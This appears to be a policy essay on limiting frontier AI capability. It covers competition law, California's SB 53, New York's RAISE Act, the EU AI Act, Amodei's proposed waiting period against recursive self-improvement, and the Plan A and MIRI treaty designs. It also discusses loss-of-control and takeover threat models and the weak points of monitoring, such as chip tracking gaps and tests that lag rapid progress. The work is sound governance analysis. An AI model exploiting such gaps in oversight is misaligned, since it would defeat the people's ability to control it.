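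The suspicion has a sound economic basis. In economist Gan's model of three companies racing to develop AI, each spends half its compute on capability research. If they all slowed down, they could use most of that compute to serve paying customers, and might profit from the agreement even if AI posed no danger.

However, a cartel of leaders works badly if customers can go elsewhere. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could form a cartel like that of the oil producers, partly because Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, does not want to join one. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped improving their models for a year, Meta and the Chinese developers would probably catch up and take some of their customers. A cap that also bound those rivals would protect the leaders much better, but it would also do more for safety, so the number of companies that a cap covers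 can't show whether it is a cartel.

How companies use the freed compute is a better guide to whether they want safety or only profit. Gan's simulations of a 12-month pause showed that a pause can lower the risk much more if the freed compute goes to safety research instead of customers. An exemption could therefore require companies to use that compute for safety and let outsiders check. It could also let smaller developers catch up to the leaders' present level, and forbid any discussion of prices. Companies that wanted only to protect their profits would have little reason to seek an exemption on those terms.

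The argument that competition law blocks a real safety measure is strongest for a pause that no company would risk alone. It is a poor excuse for a company that hasn't taken the safety steps it can take alone. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed an antitrust waiver, Anthropic to delay its next training run by six weeks and OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

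## What would laws and treaties that cap every developer require?

Companies that slow down because a law requires it haven't made an agreement with one another, so competition law doesn't prevent them from doing so. But a law applies only to developers that operate or sell in the country that passes it, and a treaty binds only the countries that join. Each proposal's success therefore depends largely on how it deals with developers that remain outside the cap.

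### What present law requires

California, New York and the European Union all have laws on frontier AI, but none of them limits how capable a model may be.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states require developers to publish summaries of their test results, a framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and "system cards" on the capabilities and risks of their models. The New York legislature first passed a stricter version that would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

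Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which can make a company's promise something close to a legal cap. If Anthropic's framework still contained a duty to pause, the state could enforce it. But a company can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The fine is also at most $1 million per violation, which is far too little to change the incentives of competing companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

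The EU's AI Act has more force. It covers every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and it presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

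But the Commission learns about problems partly from the companies, which don't report everything. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the reporting duty covers. A legal cap triggered by a serious incident would have the same weakness.

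Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise to go on developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This is a cap by tests, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The code lets a developer skip evaluation by independent outsiders if its new model is no riskier than one already on the market, meaning that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and creates no new kind of danger. This is a form of marginal risk test, but stricter than those in most companies' competitor clauses. The older model must have been on sale before the code appeared or have passed a full risk assessment, and the developer must know a good deal about its design and safeguards. In practice the older model is usually one of the developer's own, so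 a company can't easily use a careless rival's model to avoid outside evaluation.

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. A developer that sells nothing in Europe escapes both.

### Amodei's principles for an American law

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His November principles would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, instead of only before selling it. The earlier assessments matter for a cap because a model available only inside the company may still help to build its successor.

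The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors, one after another, without human intervention or understanding. A company that finished a frontier model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. In the meantime, the company could presumably sell the model, and its researchers could keep working with the older one.

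Lifland and colleagues estimated the effect of a wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, however small. It would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges. Even the longer delay is less than two waiting periods, although the wait would apply repeatedly. This is probably because companies lose only the difference between the newest model and the one before.

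The estimate is also generous, as Lifland points out, because Amodei's wait covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. Ten models, each 5% better than the last, would add up to a 63% improvement, though each step might be too small to count as significant. A law could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the one the company was using for research 90 days earlier.

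Amodei's other strong measure would let the government block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This measure is the only one of the principles that could stop a developer outright, and it could become a loose or a strict cap, depending on what officials considered unacceptable.

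That discretion worries even people who support the power. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers officials' judgment to the companies', because companies weigh the risks against their own profits. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much compute a company may spend on AI research, which officials could enforce without deciding whether any particular model was safe. In the economist Gan's models, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a company that cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 5% would still advance at about 32% of its former speed. A compute limit therefore has to be severe to slow research much, and it applies equally to safe and dangerous models.

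Amodei wants two further conditions that would limit what the companies get in return. States would remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies would stay liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they have obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both conditions, though he finds much else in the essay inadequate.

### Would the law protect the companies that asked for it?

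David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape a law to keep out competitors. He argued that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, but would crush the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of annual revenue from a company that earned $50 billion and 10% from one that earned $100 million.

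Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft counts any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as a frontier system. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected the threshold to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

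He has a point about the threshold. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations takes roughly 3.5 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $7 million at $2 an hour. Many startups could already afford that, and it will get cheaper, so the threshold could cover small companies as well as large ones. California's revenue floor avoids this problem, and Congress could copy it.

For a capability cap, however, a threshold that rises with the industry is just as troublesome. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in two years a developer can match today's $10^{25}$ run with about a ninth of the compute. Keeping a dangerous ability out of reach therefore requires lowering the threshold over time, whereas sparing small companies requires raising it. VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly those that anyone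 can download and alter. No single threshold can serve both purposes, so a law would probably need a revenue floor for its paperwork requirements and a separate test for dangerous capabilities that applied to every developer.

Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Europe will soon try a strict version of product liability, under rules that start on 9 December. Liability is attractive because nobody has to set a threshold in advance and a small company pays only if its model does harm. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion a year, but the company can expect to lose only $20 billion,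 so it has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability.

Some critics share Sacks's suspicion but still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Regulating without letting them design the rules seems the better response to the capture problem. A waiting period doesn't obviously favour the company that proposed it, since it most hurts whichever company has the best model for AI research.

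### Is a domestic slowdown long enough?

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that no American law can gain enough time. Amodei writes in the November essay that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small", and he says little there about other countries. Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown might be enough. Lifland prefers a much longer slowdown because he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI.

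If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a waiting period that delayed American companies by 3.5 to 5 months would reduce a seven-month lead to between two and three and a half months. The United States could therefore probably keep its lead through Amodei's wait, but not through one several times as long. The 17 months of safety research in Gan's model are longer than most estimates of the lead, and the AI Futures Project envisions a decade. The two sides could agree on every clause of the law and still disagree about whether it would help, because they disagree about how long the safety research will take.

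An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei would slow them down by other means. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills on chip exports and chip security, and argues that the American advantage is large enough to leave room for reasonable precautions. His September plan also had the United States seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Those aims may conflict, since the controls are among the few things the United States could offer to relax in exchange for a Chinese cap. But if it relaxed them first and the talks failed, it would have given up part of the lead that makes room for a domestic slowdown.

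### Two designs for a treaty

The two most detailed proposals for a treaty both start with the United States and China. One is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The other is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its terms.

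| Term | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the cap | Fast but supervised progress up to the level of human geniuses, then a halt | No training above $10^{24}$ operations, and no research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Timing | Agreement in 2029, pause from 2035 | As soon as governments will sign |
| Who must join | The United States and China | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible |
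| Non-parties | Control of the chip supply keeps them from building large AI systems | Export controls, then sanctions and visa bans, and finally disruption of their projects |
| Penalty for breach | The other side's ability to put the cheater's computing power out of action | The same steps as for non-parties |
| Way out | A restart in 2040 | When experts agree that they can align superintelligence, possibly after decades |

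#### Plan A

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal, an old and simple idea. Under the plan, the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither has to worry that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Scott Alexander, who opposes stopping alone, wrote parts of Plan A, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* he calls the joint regulator its linchpin.

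Under the deal, developers would first increase AI capability rapidly in the early 2030s, in data centres that both sides can monitor. They would halt around 2035, when models are about as capable as human geniuses, and spend the next five years on alignment. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Even with this "slowdown", the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

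Rapid growth makes it easier to persuade governments to join the deal, because they give up very little. It also creates the plan's main danger, which is that the halt might come too late. The regulator has to recognise the level at which to stop when AI systems are already about as clever as the people supervising them, and its tests could miss that level if they lagged by even a few months during rapid progress.

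According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5% of chips, using equipment that would take one or two years to develop. That would leave about 300,000 of today's 20 million advanced chips untracked. The plan assumes it would take about ten years before anyone could build dangerous AI with untracked chips, so the pause can't continue indefinitely while researchers work on alignment. If they weren't ready in 2040, the governments would have to choose between restarting anyway and continuing a pause they could no longer check.

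The plan's deterrent is "mutual assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke the deal would risk retaliation against its own data centres. This could work between two powers with large, visible data centres, but it would do little against a group using a few thousand hidden chips.

#### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would stop progress much earlier. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI systems.

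Owners could not keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. This fits reasonably well with the limits on training runs. If 20,000 H100s can perform $10^{27}$ operations in two years, as the researcher Parshall calculated, 16 of them would need about two and a half years to reach $10^{24}$. But they would pass $10^{22}$ in about nine days, so the rules for medium-sized runs would depend on people's honesty or on the other methods of detection.

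A limit on compute alone would gradually stop working. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after five years a training run of $10^{24}$ operations could achieve what takes 243 times as many today, or about $2.4 \times 10^{26}$. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances frontier AI or would help people evade the monitoring. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from a permitted list.

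The research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft and probably the hardest to negotiate. Inspectors can count chips, but a better algorithm is harder to detect because it may be only a page of mathematics. A government would have to tell its scientists which ideas they may not pursue, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues point to similar restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but that research also requires special materials, which are easier to control than ideas.

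The restrictions would end only when the dangers had passed. Possible conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus among experts that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. *A short summary of AI 2040* calls the alternative to Plan A a "complete and permanent pause", which goes further than the draft. Requiring consensus could prolong the pause for a very long time, since one sceptical government might refuse to accept that alignment was solved. Plan A instead relies on a date, which may arrive before the science is ready.

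### What happens to a country that stays out?

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without global enforcement, would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. That would be useful, but they think decades may be necessary. Countries outside the cap therefore matter more the longer it is meant to last.

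Under MIRI's draft, the frontier stands still, so an outsider gets closer to it every year. Under Plan A, members keep advancing until 2035, so for the first six years an outsider has to catch up with a moving frontier using fewer chips. From 2035, Plan A's frontier also stands still, but at a much more dangerous level. Members would have to keep outsiders from reaching the frontier for five years under Plan A and perhaps 30 under MIRI's draft.

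Both designs rely first on controlling the supply of chips. A coalition that included the home countries of the few companies that make advanced chips could refuse to supply anyone outside it. MIRI's draft adds rewards for joining, such as security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined trade limits with aid for poorer countries.

If pressure fails, MIRI's draft lets members "disrupt, slow, or impede" the outsider's work by other means, which plausibly include sabotage or military strikes. This threat might deter a small country but would be far less credible against a nuclear power. Such a country might defy the threat if it believed that superintelligence was its only chance of catching up.

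This is why both plans need the United States and China at the start. Together, the two could probably manage a smaller country that stays out. If either refuses, neither plan offers a real solution, because the refusing country has its own chips or the means to develop them, its own researchers, and nuclear weapons. For that case, the AI Futures Project has a Plan B, which combines the slow American restart that Lifland proposes if talks fail with efforts to slow China down. Plan B is a unilateral slowdown limited by the size of the American lead, so it has the same problem that the treaty was meant to solve.

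Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project's proposed temporary joint pause, which is less strict than MIRI's proposal, has already drawn objections from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence must end in disaster.

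### What governments have agreed to so far

By early December 2026, no government had agreed to limit the capability of AI. Governments and companies had signed several statements about AI safety, but the lists of signatories differ in awkward ways:

| | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
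| China | Signed | Not a party | Did not sign |
| United Kingdom | Did not sign | Not a party | Signed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Not parties | Signed | Signed |
| Google and Meta | Not parties | Signed | Did not sign |
| Cap on capability | None | None | None |

The White House accord is the clearest statement of the American position. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: a company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether these measures will become law, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead while the companies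 police themselves. The accord sets no penalty for developers that refuse to join or for signatories that break their commitments.

Other American leaders have said much the same. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium in September, warned about China and said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The companies say that only a law can bind everyone. Without such a law, and with competition law making a private agreement risky, each American company is left with only the restraint it is willing to practise alone.

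The Paris Call of 9 November includes more countries but fewer of the leading developers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and a tenth company, Sakana AI. The American treasury secretary joined the discussions, but the United States didn't sign.

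The Call's signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, faster warnings about serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. They promise outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The strongest promise is that developers will build mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and internal use, but there is no rule about when to use them. Stanciuc notes that the Call contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak.

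Still, the Call's signatories could apply more pressure than the document proposes. Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment that chip factories need, so those two governments could help enforce a cap on countries that rejected it. They probably wouldn't try without the United States, whose companies supply some of the equipment's parts and buy many of the chips.

China's position is less clear. It signed the 2025 statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, along with 57 other countries, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. That July its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Both steps support international governance in general terms, but neither commits China to limit its AI development. Its absence from the Paris Call is little evidence of whether it would accept a cap that also bound the United States, because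 the Call didn't offer one.

The United States and China have taken one small step together. In September the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a decision Amodei welcomes in his November essay. A hotline could help with the false alarms that might otherwise end a cap early, though it doesn't cap anything itself. Demis Hassabis has endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. The American and Chinese governments could probably accept that principle without slowing down, since each could say its developers already follow it.
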